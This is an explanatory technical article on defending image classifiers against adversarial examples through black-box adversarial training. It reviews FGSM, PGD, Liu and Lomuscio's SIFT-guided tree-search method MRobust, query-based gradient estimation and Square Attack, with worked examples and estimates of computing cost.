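# Black-box adversarial training as a defence against transferred attacks on image classifiers

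## Adversarial examples, attackers' knowledge and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image that somebody has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In adversarial training, a common defence, the developer makes such images while training the model and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Developers usually make them by computing how the model's own error changes with each pixel. Black-box adversarial training finds the images without this computation, by search, by querying the model, or by taking them from other models. It mainly addresses transfer attacks, in which an attacker builds an adversarial example on one model and uses it unchanged against another.

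### Small changes and how to measure them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They could make every network they studied misclassify every image they tried by adding a change that was hard to see. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the term while helping to write that paper. He notes that the field has no agreed definition, and he would drop the requirement that the change be small. Most experiments keep the requirement because an image very close to a labelled one can be given the same label without anyone having to inspect it. Goodfellow adds that an adversarial example need not fool the model, which is why it makes sense to speak of a model's accuracy on adversarial examples.

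The usual limit is the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, the rule is

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon .$$

The expression on the left is the ℓ∞ norm of the difference, which is its largest entry in absolute value. An attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε, and so cannot erase the stroke that identifies a digit as a 7. Image files normally store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but many networks receive those values divided by 255, and papers quote ε on either scale. An ε of 8 on the scale to 255 is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the scale from 0 to 1, and an ε of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1 is 25.5/255.

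MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes including frog, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, about ten times the 8/255 it used on CIFAR-10. MNIST tolerates the larger budget because its pixels encode little more than ink or no ink, and people can still read a digit after a large shift in grey level. With a budget above 0.5, however, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, from which no classifier can recover the original class.

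*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple account of why a change of a few hundredths per pixel can matter. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays the same. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 (chosen only for illustration) and ε = 0.1 would raise the score by about 3.9.

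Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do, because its effects on the network's output mostly cancel out. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, the digits were hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Perturbations designed for a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

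### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs some information about the model to find the right direction in which to change each pixel. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) defines three attackers by what they can see. All three can draw images from the training data's distribution, and the paper measures their success by the target model's error rate on the images they produce.

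- The white-box attacker has the training algorithm, the architecture, the training data, the random numbers used in training and the final parameters. With these they can compute any gradient they like.
- The non-interactive black-box attacker knows the training algorithm and the architecture but has neither the random numbers nor the parameters, and cannot send the target any inputs while preparing the attack. They train a model of their own (the source model), attack it with white-box methods and present the results to the target model. This is the transfer attack.
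- The interactive black-box attacker has the same knowledge and can also submit inputs of their choice to the target, see which class it returns, and pick the next input accordingly. This is the query attack. If the target returns class scores as well, the attacker can estimate its gradient from small differences between them.

Under these definitions, even a black-box attacker knows which defence the developer used. Not everybody applies this demanding standard. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker without queries as having limited or no knowledge of the model. Mądry and colleagues count transfer attacks among "zero order" attacks, which they describe as evaluating the classifier on chosen examples, although a pure transfer attacker does not query the target before attacking. A claim of black-box robustness means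 little unless the reader knows what access the attacker had. Goodfellow complains that the literature uses "black box" inconsistently and asks that papers spell out the access they allow.

He also asks whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacks already exist when the defender starts work, the defender can train on them and usually succeeds. The problem is hard when the defender commits to a model and the attacker then responds to it. For any defence that trains on a set of adversarial examples made elsewhere, good accuracy on that same set therefore shows only that the defence works against attacks the defender already had.

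### Transfer

A transfer attack can work because different models make some of the same mistakes, as Szegedy and colleagues first observed in 2013. In one experiment, they split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained small networks on each half. They then distorted test images just enough to fool one network every time, and tested the other networks on the distorted images. A network with the same architecture, trained on the other half of the data, misclassified 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. This effect was weak, but when they scaled the perturbations up from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced 2.7%. It seems that a change just large enough to move an image across one network's decision boundary often doesn't move it across another's,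 but a somewhat larger change in the same direction crosses both.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this transfer to similar weights. They argue that models trained for the same task learn roughly similar functions, even from different data, and that a perturbation only has to point broadly in the direction of rising error to cause mistakes. They tested this by making adversarial examples on a deep network and giving them to a shallow, linear one. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their explanation does not account for every transferred mistake.

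An attacker can therefore collect similar images, train a substitute model on them, and attack that model with full access to its gradients, sending nothing to the target until the attack itself. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of examples that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the dataset.

### Training against the worst permitted change

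Ordinary training, or natural training, adjusts a model's parameters θ to make its loss small on unmodified images. The loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ is a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the true label $y$ of image $x$. Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training in the same terms, with the attacker written into the objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

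The inner maximisation, shown in brackets, finds the permitted change δ that raises the loss most for a given model and image. The outer part looks for parameters that keep the average loss over the data low even after that change. If a developer could bring this average close to zero, no attack within the budget would succeed, whatever the attacker knew. In practice, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, and the methods differ in how they approximate it.

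The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It treats the loss as linear near the image and takes a single step of full size:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value. The attacker raises or lowers each value according to the sign of its entry, ignoring the entry's size. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as designed to be fast rather than optimal. The method still made an ordinarily trained network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.25.

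Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel that is further than ε from its original value back to that limit. In both methods the attacker also clips pixel values to the valid range. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point within the budget. For training, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10, so each MNIST batch needs 40 gradient computations before the one that updates the model.

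They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were similar. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on input gradients alone would do much better. Their experiments do not rule out isolated images with a much higher loss, which a search that does not follow gradients could in principle find.

One step of adversarial training then runs as follows:

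1. Draw a batch of labelled images from the training set.
2. Keep the model's weights fixed and perturb each image within the budget, by FGSM, PGD or another method, so that the loss rises.
3. Keep the perturbed images fixed, compute the loss on them with their original labels, and change the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

The next batch gets new perturbations because the model has changed. Some versions of adversarial training mix in clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and perturbed images equal weight. With FGSM examples at ε = 0.25, they cut an MNIST network's error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples made on the original network and transferred to the adversarially trained one gave a slightly higher error, 19.6%.

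### Two gradients

Suppose a classifier takes three-pixel images and computes a score $z = 2x_1-3x_2+x_3-0.3$. It converts the score into a probability for class A with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so it predicts class A when the score is positive. The image (0.6, 0.3, 0.5), which belongs to class A, has a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62, so the model classifies it correctly.

For an FGSM step with ε = 0.1, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the three pixels, which is (−0.755, 1.133, −0.378). The step moves each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives the altered image (0.5, 0.4, 0.4). The score of this image is −0.1, so the probability of class A falls to 0.475 and the model picks the wrong class. FGSM is exact for a linear model like this one, meaning that no other change of at most 0.1 per pixel increases the loss more.

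Training instead uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and the constant, with the altered image held fixed. This gradient is (−0.262, −0.210, −0.210) for the three weights and −0.525 for the constant. Subtracting half of it gives weights of about 2.13, −2.90 and 1.10 and a constant of about −0.04. The altered image now scores 0.31, so the model classifies it correctly. Since the weights have kept their signs, this is still the worst image within the budget, and the model is now robust on this one example.

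An attack needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to change the image, while training needs the gradient with respect to the weights to change the model. "Black-box" adversarial training normally means that the developer does without the input gradient but still uses the weight gradient. Step 2 above therefore uses another method, and step 3 is unchanged.

Step 3 does not depend on how the perturbed images were found. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory. For a smooth loss, the theorem implies that the weight gradient at the worst permitted image gives a direction that lowers the whole min-max objective. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and PGD only approximates the worst image, but the procedure worked in their experiments. Because the theorem concerns the image itself, an equally damaging image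 from a search or from another model would work as well, though whether black-box methods produce such images is an open question.

### Reasons to do without the input gradient

Giving up the input gradient saves little computation, because a developer who already computes weight gradients can get input gradients from much the same calculation. In some situations, however, the input gradient is missing, useless or unwelcome.

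Some systems contain parts that are not differentiable. For example, several proposed defences compress the image or reduce its precision before it reaches the network. Rounding a pixel value has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so no useful gradient reaches the original pixels, although the weights after the rounding step still train normally. Kurakin and colleagues describe how attackers get around this by training a differentiable substitute and transferring examples from it, and a defender can do the same.

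In other cases the defender can only query the model, perhaps because another company owns it. The defender then cannot compute the weight gradient either, and can only train something placed around the model. *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* (2022) addresses this problem with zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. In *MRobust*, Liu and Lomuscio also list security applications among the uses of a training method that needs no access to a model's internal layers.

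The remaining reason applies even to a developer with full access. When a model's own gradient is used to generate its training attacks, the model's parameters influence how strong those attacks are. Training can then reduce the loss either by making the model robust or by distorting the loss around each image so that the gradient no longer produces a strong attack, which is called gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues found this distortion in models trained on one-step attacks. To counter it, they generated some of the training examples using other, fixed models. These attacks do not weaken as the new model learns, but they also do not adapt to its weaknesses.

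An attacker without the gradient needs another way to choose which pixels to change. In the three-pixel example, there are only eight ways to move every pixel up or down by 0.1, so the attacker can try them all and find the same worst image using only the model's outputs. An MNIST image allows 2⁷⁸⁴ such combinations, a number with 237 digits, so a practical search has to leave nearly all of them untried.

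## Finding training examples by tree search: the MRobust method

MAttack, Liu and Lomuscio's search attack, has two stages. First, a feature detector finds distinctive points in the image without using the classifier. A tree search then changes pixels near those points and queries the classifier until its prediction changes. The MRobust training method runs this attack on every image in a batch and trains the network on the results.

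### Picking points from the image alone

The feature detector is SIFT (Scale Invariant Feature Transform), which David Lowe designed to recognise the same object in different photographs. It locates keypoints, which are spots that a program can find again when the picture is larger, rotated or noisier.

*Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) finds keypoints by making a series of increasingly blurred copies of an image and subtracting neighbouring copies from each other. Blurring hardly alters a flat area, so the difference there is close to zero. A white dot on a black background loses brightness at its centre as the blur widens, so the difference there is large, and largest when the blur's width matches the dot's size. The subtracted images are called "difference of Gaussians" because the blur has the bell-shaped profile of a Gaussian curve.

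A point becomes a candidate if its value is higher than those of all 26 neighbours, or lower than all of them. Eight of the neighbours surround it in the same difference image, and nine are in each of the images at the next finer and next coarser blur. Two filters then remove unreliable candidates. The first drops points with low contrast, and the second drops points on straight edges, because they look the same anywhere along the edge. In Lowe's example, a photograph of 233 by 189 pixels, the contrast filter reduced 832 candidates to 729, and the edge filter reduced those to 536.

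SIFT also records each keypoint's orientation and a summary of its surroundings, which help match objects between photographs, but the location matters most for MAttack. The keypoints don't depend on the classifier, so each training image keeps the same keypoints throughout training.

### Building a tree of pixel changes

Programs that play Go use Monte Carlo tree search because they cannot follow every possible continuation of a game. They simulate many partly random games from the current position and more often retry the moves that have done well so far. In MAttack, a move is a change to one pixel. Each node of the tree represents a pixel, and a path down the tree represents a sequence of pixels to change.

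For each image, Algorithm 1 of the paper works as follows:

1. Run SIFT on the clean image and collect the keypoints.
2. Take the most promising keypoint as the root of a tree.
3. *Selection*: starting at the root, move to the child with the highest score, and repeat until reaching a node that has no children yet.
4. *Expansion*: add one or more new nodes below it.
5. *Simulation*: play on from a new node and check the outcome. It counts as a win if changing these pixels fools the classifier, and as a loss otherwise.
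6. *Backpropagation*: update the records of every node on the path back to the root.
7. Return to step 2, unless the search has found an "effective" adversarial example, meaning one whose total change stays within the budget.

The search may change several regions of the image, each with its own path, and the budget ε applies to all of them together. In the experiments, ε is 0.1.

The score in step 3 is

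$$C_i=\frac{w_i}{n_i}+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_i}{n_i}} .$$

Liu and Lomuscio call it a confidence value, though it is unrelated to the classifier's confidence in its prediction. They define $w_i$ as the inverse of the Euclidean distances for the node after the i-th move, $n_i$ as the number of visits to that node, and $N_i$ as the total number of visits. The exploration parameter $c$ is "theoretically equal" to √2. They do not specify what the distance is between. The most natural reading is that it is between the original image and the altered one, and that $w_i$ is summed over visits, so that $w_i/n_i$ is an average. If so, the first term is larger for pixels that have led to small changes, and the second is larger for pixels that the search has rarely tried.

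Suppose the search has made 60 visits and is choosing between two pixels. Pixel A has had 40 visits and a total reward of 60, an average of 1.5. Pixel B has had 4 visits and a total reward of 4.8, an average of 1.2. (Moving about 44 pixels by 0.1 each would earn a reward of 1.5, and moving about 69 would earn 1.2.) The scores are

$$C_A=1.5+\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 60}{40}}\approx 1.95,\qquad C_B=1.2+\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 60}{4}}\approx 2.63 .$$

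The search goes to B, although A has the better average, because four visits give little information about B. If visits to B keep yielding 1.2 and the search keeps choosing B, B's score drops below A's after 11 more visits, and the search returns to A.

The usual argument for √2 assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but an inverse distance can exceed 1. Changing a single pixel by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 and therefore a reward of 10, which would outweigh the second term for many iterations.

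It is also unclear how much the rewards can guide a search that ends at its first success. Liu and Lomuscio do not say what a loss adds to $w_i$. If it adds nothing, every node has a reward of zero until the first win, so the score depends only on the number of visits. The search would then spread its trials evenly over the available pixels. The loop ends only when it finds an example within the budget, so a win that exceeds the budget might supply some reward earlier, but the paper doesn't describe this case.

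### From the search to a training method

Algorithm 2, MRobust itself, starts from a network with random weights. It reads a batch of m images, runs MAttack on each against the current network, and performs one training step on the m altered images. It repeats this until training converges. The pseudocode is slightly ambiguous about which images the training step uses, because its symbol for the batch earlier meant a mixture of clean and altered images. In the accompanying text, however, Liu and Lomuscio feed the network the full batch of altered images, so the weight update apparently uses no clean images.

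"Backpropagation" has two unrelated meanings here. In the tree search, it means passing a simulation's result back up the tree, which requires only some counting. In neural network training, it means computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, layer by layer from the output backwards. MRobust's training step uses the second kind, as ordinary training does.

Liu and Lomuscio write that their method needs no access to the model's internal layers. This is true of MAttack, which can work with even less information than most query attacks because the predicted class is enough to decide between a win and a loss. The weight update, however, does need this access because it passes through every layer. MRobust therefore suits a developer who owns the network but lacks a useful input gradient, not one who can only query it.

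The pseudocode does not cover two cases. At the start of training, the network is random and misclassifies about nine in ten unaltered images. Liu and Lomuscio define an adversarial example by a change in the network's prediction, so if an image is already misclassified, the change could even produce the correct class. They do not explain what the search does with these images. Towards the end of training, if the method works, there will be images for which no permitted change fools the network. The loop in Algorithm 1 ends only when the network is fooled, so as written it would never finish on these images. The implementation must have had some limit, but the paper does not give one.

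### An earlier search built from the same parts

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, had already combined SIFT with Monte Carlo tree search to find adversarial examples. Liu and Lomuscio do not cite this work. The two searches have much in common. Both use the inverse distance as a reward, and both use the same selection score, since √(2 ln N / n) in the earlier formula equals √2·√(ln N / n).

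Wicker and colleagues describe the search as a game between two players. One player chooses a keypoint, and the other chooses a pixel near it and whether to raise or lower its value. The second player may cooperate with the first, work against it, or choose at random. In the experiments the players cooperate, which makes the game an ordinary search for the adversarial example closest to the original image.

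They also address a problem that MAttack leaves open, that keypoints need not involve every pixel. They turn each keypoint into a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on its location, as wide as the keypoint is large and weighted by the strength of its response. The distributions have no sharp edge, so the search prefers pixels near strong keypoints but can still reach the others.

| | 2017 search | MAttack |
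|---|---|---|
| Pixels it may change | Any, with those near strong keypoints more likely | Those in regions around keypoints |
| Change to one pixel | All the way to 0 or 1 | At most 0.1 |
| Aim on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | As few changed pixels as possible | Any change within the budget that fools the network |
| When it stops | At a time limit, or when the best result stops improving | At the first success |
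| Purpose | Testing a finished network | Making training examples |

With a limit of one minute per image, the 2017 search fooled an MNIST network by changing an average of 14.1 pixels per image across 1,000 images. Wicker and colleagues compare this with figures from Carlini and Wagner's paper. Carlini and Wagner's own gradient-based attack needed 8.5 pixels, and two versions of an older attack, which uses gradients to rank pixels by influence, needed 17 and 20. A search without gradients can therefore come fairly close to gradient-based attacks, at least when it may turn a black pixel white.

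MAttack is not allowed to do that, because its budget is 0.1 per pixel. If the network's score were a weighted sum of the pixels, moving 14 pixels by 1 would have the same effect as moving about 140 pixels of similar weight by 0.1. A path in the tree would then need about 140 moves instead of 14. Wicker and colleagues estimated the number of game states for small images at roughly 1000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, assuming paths of about 20 moves. For 140 moves, the same estimate gives 10⁴²⁰. Real networks are not linear, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the good results of the 2017 search do not carry over to the smaller budget.

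The earlier search's theoretical guarantees don't carry over either. Wicker and colleagues prove that their search finds the closest adversarial example on a grid of pixel values once it has explored the whole tree. Under further conditions on how sharply the network's output can change, it can also establish that no adversarial example exists. They note that a full search may be impractical and stop early in their experiments. A search that stops at its first success and leaves out part of the image would have no such guarantee, even with unlimited time.

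MRobust's main addition is the training loop. Wicker and colleagues test networks after training and do not use the examples to improve them.

### The first success and the worst case

Liu and Lomuscio give MRobust the usual min-max objective, which calls for the worst permitted change. Algorithm 1 instead accepts any permitted change that fools the network. If its reward has any effect, it steers the search towards images that differ as little as possible from the original. Such images tend to lie just across the decision boundary, where the network is only slightly wrong. PGD, by contrast, keeps raising the loss for a fixed number of steps even after the prediction has changed.

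The earlier three-pixel classifier, with the score $z=2x_1-3x_2+x_3-0.3$, illustrates the effect on training. For the class A image (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) and a budget of 0.2, raising the second pixel to 0.5 lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.1, so the search can stop after one move, with a loss of 0.74. Moving all three pixels as far as the budget allows gives the image (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), with a score of −0.7 and a higher loss of 1.10.

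Suppose the developer trains on the image that the search found, subtracting half of the weight gradient from the weights. The classifier now classifies that image correctly, with a score of 0.39, but it still misclassifies the worst image, which has a score of −0.27.

The next search, however, can no longer succeed by changing only the second pixel. It must also change the first, so it produces a stronger example. If this continued until no permitted change fooled the classifier, the classifier would be robust, even though the developer had never trained it on the worst case. Stopping each search at its first success may therefore slow training without making the final classifier less robust, provided the search can find whatever mistakes remain.

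A search that cannot change some of the pixels fails this condition. If it could change only the second pixel, it would find nothing after the first training step, and the developer would conclude that the image was safe even though the three-pixel change still fooled the classifier. Similarly, a model can learn to weaken its own gradient attacks, but here the search stops finding training examples because the network has become robust to the changes the search can make.

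Liu and Lomuscio's *Robustness Learning via Decision Tree Search Robust Optimisation* presents a different method that uses a decision tree search "targeting the worst-case data points". It too gains efficiency by concentrating on small regions.

### How much of a digit the search can reach

Lowe reports about 2,000 keypoints for a typical image of 500 by 500 pixels, or one for every 125 pixels. His smaller example image has one for every 82 pixels. At these densities, an MNIST digit of 28 by 28 pixels would have between six and ten keypoints, and a CIFAR-10 image between eight and thirteen.

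A digit could well have fewer keypoints than estimated, because Lowe's figures come from detailed photographs, while most of a digit image is blank background. Lowe observes that a white circle on black has a single maximum, and that a very elongated ellipse has one near each end. A handwritten 1 is shaped much like such an ellipse, so it might have only two or three keypoints. Lowe also first doubles the width and height of the image, which increases the number of stable keypoints almost fourfold. Without that step, the estimate for an average digit falls to about two. Algorithm 1 cannot start on an image that has no keypoints.

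Liu and Lomuscio do not say how far from a keypoint the search may go. If it could change a 5 by 5 patch of pixels around each of six to ten keypoints, and the patches did not overlap, it could change 150 to 250 of the 784 pixels. In a linear model with weights of similar size, changing those pixels could have between a fifth and a third of the effect of changing every pixel.

A network trained this way could learn not to rely too heavily on single pixels at the ends, corners and crossings of strokes. But its training examples would include few of the faint patterns that gradient attacks spread across the whole image, including the empty background.

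We can expect some benefit beyond the patches themselves, for two reasons. Keypoints fall in different places on different digits, so over 60,000 training images they probably cover most of the area where people write. The networks in the experiments are also convolutional. They apply the same small filters at every position in the image, so a filter that becomes less sensitive in one place becomes less sensitive everywhere. Neither argument covers an attacker who makes small, coordinated changes to all parts of one image.

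SIFT keypoints may not be the right places to search. SIFT finds features that help a program match photographs, and Wicker and colleagues warn against assuming that neural networks detect the same ones. They therefore let the classifier's responses change the weight of each keypoint during the search. They add that a tree search can learn where to search even from a random starting distribution, only more slowly. Their method treats keypoints as a first guess that the search can correct, whereas MAttack uses them to limit where it searches.

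Liu and Lomuscio defend their restriction by arguing that real applications normally clean up an image before it reaches the network, for instance by removing noise, so only changes at promising points need attention. This is plausible for scattered noise, but the argument depends on a cleaning step that their training algorithm does not include, and it assumes that the step would also remove a pattern an attacker designed to survive it.

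### Missing details and the cost of searching

A reader who wanted to repeat the experiments would have to guess at much of the method. Liu and Lomuscio do not report:

- how many queries the search makes per image, or when it gives up;
- how long a search takes, or how long training takes in hours;
- how much a single move changes a pixel, and how the search chooses between raising and lowering it;
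- how large the regions are, how many the search uses, and how long a path may become;
- the SIFT settings, the number of keypoints per image, and the rule for choosing the most promising one;
- the batch size.

The missing times matter most, because the paper presents MRobust as computationally attractive. In the 2021 doctoral thesis *Robustness against adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, Liu explains that adversarial training on MNIST needs more than 100,000 altered images before robustness improves considerably, and that making them takes a lot of computation. Liu and Lomuscio therefore search only the promising parts of an image, which they say reduces the number of examples that training needs. But training can still take longer overall if each example takes more time to make. On MNIST, PGD training computes each of its 40 gradients for a whole batch at once, while a tree search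 makes its queries for one image largely in sequence, since each result affects where it searches next.

The speed of the earlier search gives a rough idea of how much computing time MRobust might need. Wicker and colleagues needed about 0.3 seconds per image on a network that recognises traffic lights, where changing one pixel was often enough. At that speed, one pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images would take five hours. At one minute per image, their limit for MNIST, it would take almost six weeks. Liu and Lomuscio plot 2,000 epochs of training on MNIST. If an epoch means one full pass over the data, as it usually does, that is 120 million searches, which would take more than a year at 0.3 seconds each unless many ran in parallel. They may have used a much faster search or counted epochs differently, but readers can't tell from their paper. In the thesis, Liu presents the decision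 tree search as a way to speed up the search.

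## Estimating gradients and searching at random through queries

MAttack uses each query only to check whether the network's prediction changed. Many classifiers also return a probability for each class, which shows whether a small change helped even when the prediction stayed the same. With these probabilities, a developer can also carry out the inner maximisation by estimating the input gradient and then following it as PGD does, or by trying random changes and keeping those that raise the loss.

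### Measuring the slope one pixel at a time

To find out how the loss depends on one pixel, a developer can raise the pixel slightly, lower it slightly, and compare the two losses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on this idea. Their estimate for pixel value i is

$$\hat g_i=\frac{f(x+h\,e_i)-f(x-h\,e_i)}{2h},$$

where $f$ is the function the attacker wants to change (here the loss), $e_i$ is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else, and $h$ is a small step, 0.0001 in their experiments. This is a central difference, and it takes two queries per pixel value. A forward difference compares the raised pixel with the unaltered image instead. One query on the unaltered image then serves for every pixel, so an image with d values needs d + 1 queries rather than 2d, but the estimate is less accurate.

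For the class A image (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) in the earlier three-pixel classifier, the central difference is more accurate than the forward difference. The true slope of the loss with respect to the second pixel is 1.133. With a large step of 0.1, raising the pixel gives a loss of 0.598 and lowering it gives 0.371, so the central difference is 1.135. The unaltered image has a loss of 0.474, so the forward difference is 1.24.

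Estimating a full gradient takes many queries for large images, so Chen and colleagues pick 128 pixel values at random, estimate the slope for each, change those values, and pick again. They use the logarithms of the class probabilities because a trained network often gives almost all the probability to one class, and the probabilities themselves then hardly change. They also argue that rough estimates are good enough, since FGSM succeeds using only the signs of the gradient.

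A developer might want to use this method on a system that rounds its input to whole numbers between 0 and 255, but a change of 0.0001 usually disappears in the rounding, which makes the estimated slope zero. The developer would need a step of about 1/255, roughly 40 times larger.

### Random directions

A cheaper estimate changes all the pixels at once, in a random direction, and records how much the loss moves. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, average this over q directions. For a single image, their estimator is

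$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{d}{\mu}\big[f(x+\mu u_i)-f(x)\big]\,u_i ,$$

where each $u_i$ is a random direction of length 1 and μ is a small step. It takes q + 1 queries, however many pixels the image has.

A gradient estimate based on a single direction can be misleading. In the three-pixel classifier, the weights 2, −3 and 1 add up to zero, so brightening all three pixels equally leaves the score unchanged. A developer who drew that direction would estimate a gradient of zero for every pixel.

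The average of many such estimates is correct apart from a small error due to the step size, but any single estimate is noisy. With d input values and q random directions, its expected squared error is about d/q times the squared length of the true gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 192 random directions give a squared error about 16 times the gradient's squared length. Even 3,072 random directions leave an error about as large as the gradient, because the directions partly overlap. Forward differences avoid this overlap by changing one value at a time, and they recover the gradient almost exactly with the same number of queries.

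Attackers can tolerate this noise. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) attacked classifiers with natural evolution strategies, which also estimate a gradient from random perturbations. The attack needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier methods. But an attacker may only need to fool a finished model on a few images, whereas a developer has to attack every training image again in every epoch.

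### The bill for one epoch of CIFAR-10

Estimating one gradient with respect to a CIFAR-10 image by central differences takes 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 queries. Seven PGD steps take 43,008 queries per image, so one epoch over the 50,000 training images takes about 2.15 billion. On MNIST, with 784 pixels, 40 steps and 60,000 images, an epoch takes about 3.76 billion.

PGD with real gradients needs seven forward and seven backward passes per CIFAR-10 image. A query is one forward pass, and a backward pass takes roughly twice as long, so PGD's seven steps take about as long as 21 queries. Central differences therefore take about 2,000 times as long as PGD. On a machine that classifies 10,000 images a second (a speed chosen for illustration), making the examples for one epoch would take under two minutes with PGD and about 60 hours with central differences.

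Using random directions takes fewer queries but weakens the attack. The reduction in strength is easy to calculate for a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size. The last column below gives the effect of seven steps of 2/255 from the original image, within a limit of 8/255, as a share of the effect with the exact gradient.

| Estimate | Queries per gradient | Queries per epoch | Signs correct in one estimate | Effect of seven steps |
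|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central differences | 6,144 | 2.15 billion | All | 100% |
| Forward differences | 3,073 | 1.08 billion | All | 100% |
| 192 random directions | 193 | 68 million | 60% | About 30% |
| 20 random directions | 21 | 7.4 million | 53% | About 10% |

Guessing would get 50% of the gradient's signs right. Real gradients are uneven, which helps a little because the largest entries matter most and their signs are the easiest to get right. Still, using 20 random directions would take seven times as much computation as PGD for about a tenth of the effect. A developer could make up for the noise with more steps or more directions, but would then lose much of the saving from using so few directions.

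### Square Attack: keeping the changes that help

Random search does without a gradient estimate altogether. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, start from an image that already uses the whole budget and then repaint one square at a time. For a budget ε on each pixel value, the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel, pick +ε or −ε at random and add it to the original values.
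2. Query the classifier and compute the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin is negative, the attack has succeeded.
3. Choose the size of the next square from a fixed schedule, which starts with large squares and moves to smaller ones.
4. Place the square at random. In each colour channel, pick one sign at random and set every value inside the square to its original value plus or minus ε. Clip the result to the valid range of pixel values.
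5. Query the classifier again. Keep the new square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise undo it.
6. Return to step 3, unless the classifier is now wrong or the queries have run out.

The schedule depends on one setting, the share of the image that the first square covers. Andriushchenko and colleagues used 30% for the CIFAR-10 networks they attacked. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the first square is 18 pixels wide, and the width falls to 12 pixels after 10 iterations, 9 after 50, 6 after 200 and 1 after 8,000.

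The search keeps every value of the perturbation at the edge of its permitted range because successful perturbations usually end up there. It therefore only has to choose each value's sign, whereas MAttack starts with no perturbation and builds one up pixel by pixel.

The squares suit convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. A filter responds most strongly when the change covers every pixel under it. A 6 by 6 square completely covers a 3 by 3 filter in 16 positions. With the same number of pixels, a 3 by 12 strip covers it in only 10, and a 2 by 18 strip in none. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, a standard deep network, with photographs from the ImageNet collection. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Squares with one sign per colour took 73, and half of the square attacks needed 11 or fewer.

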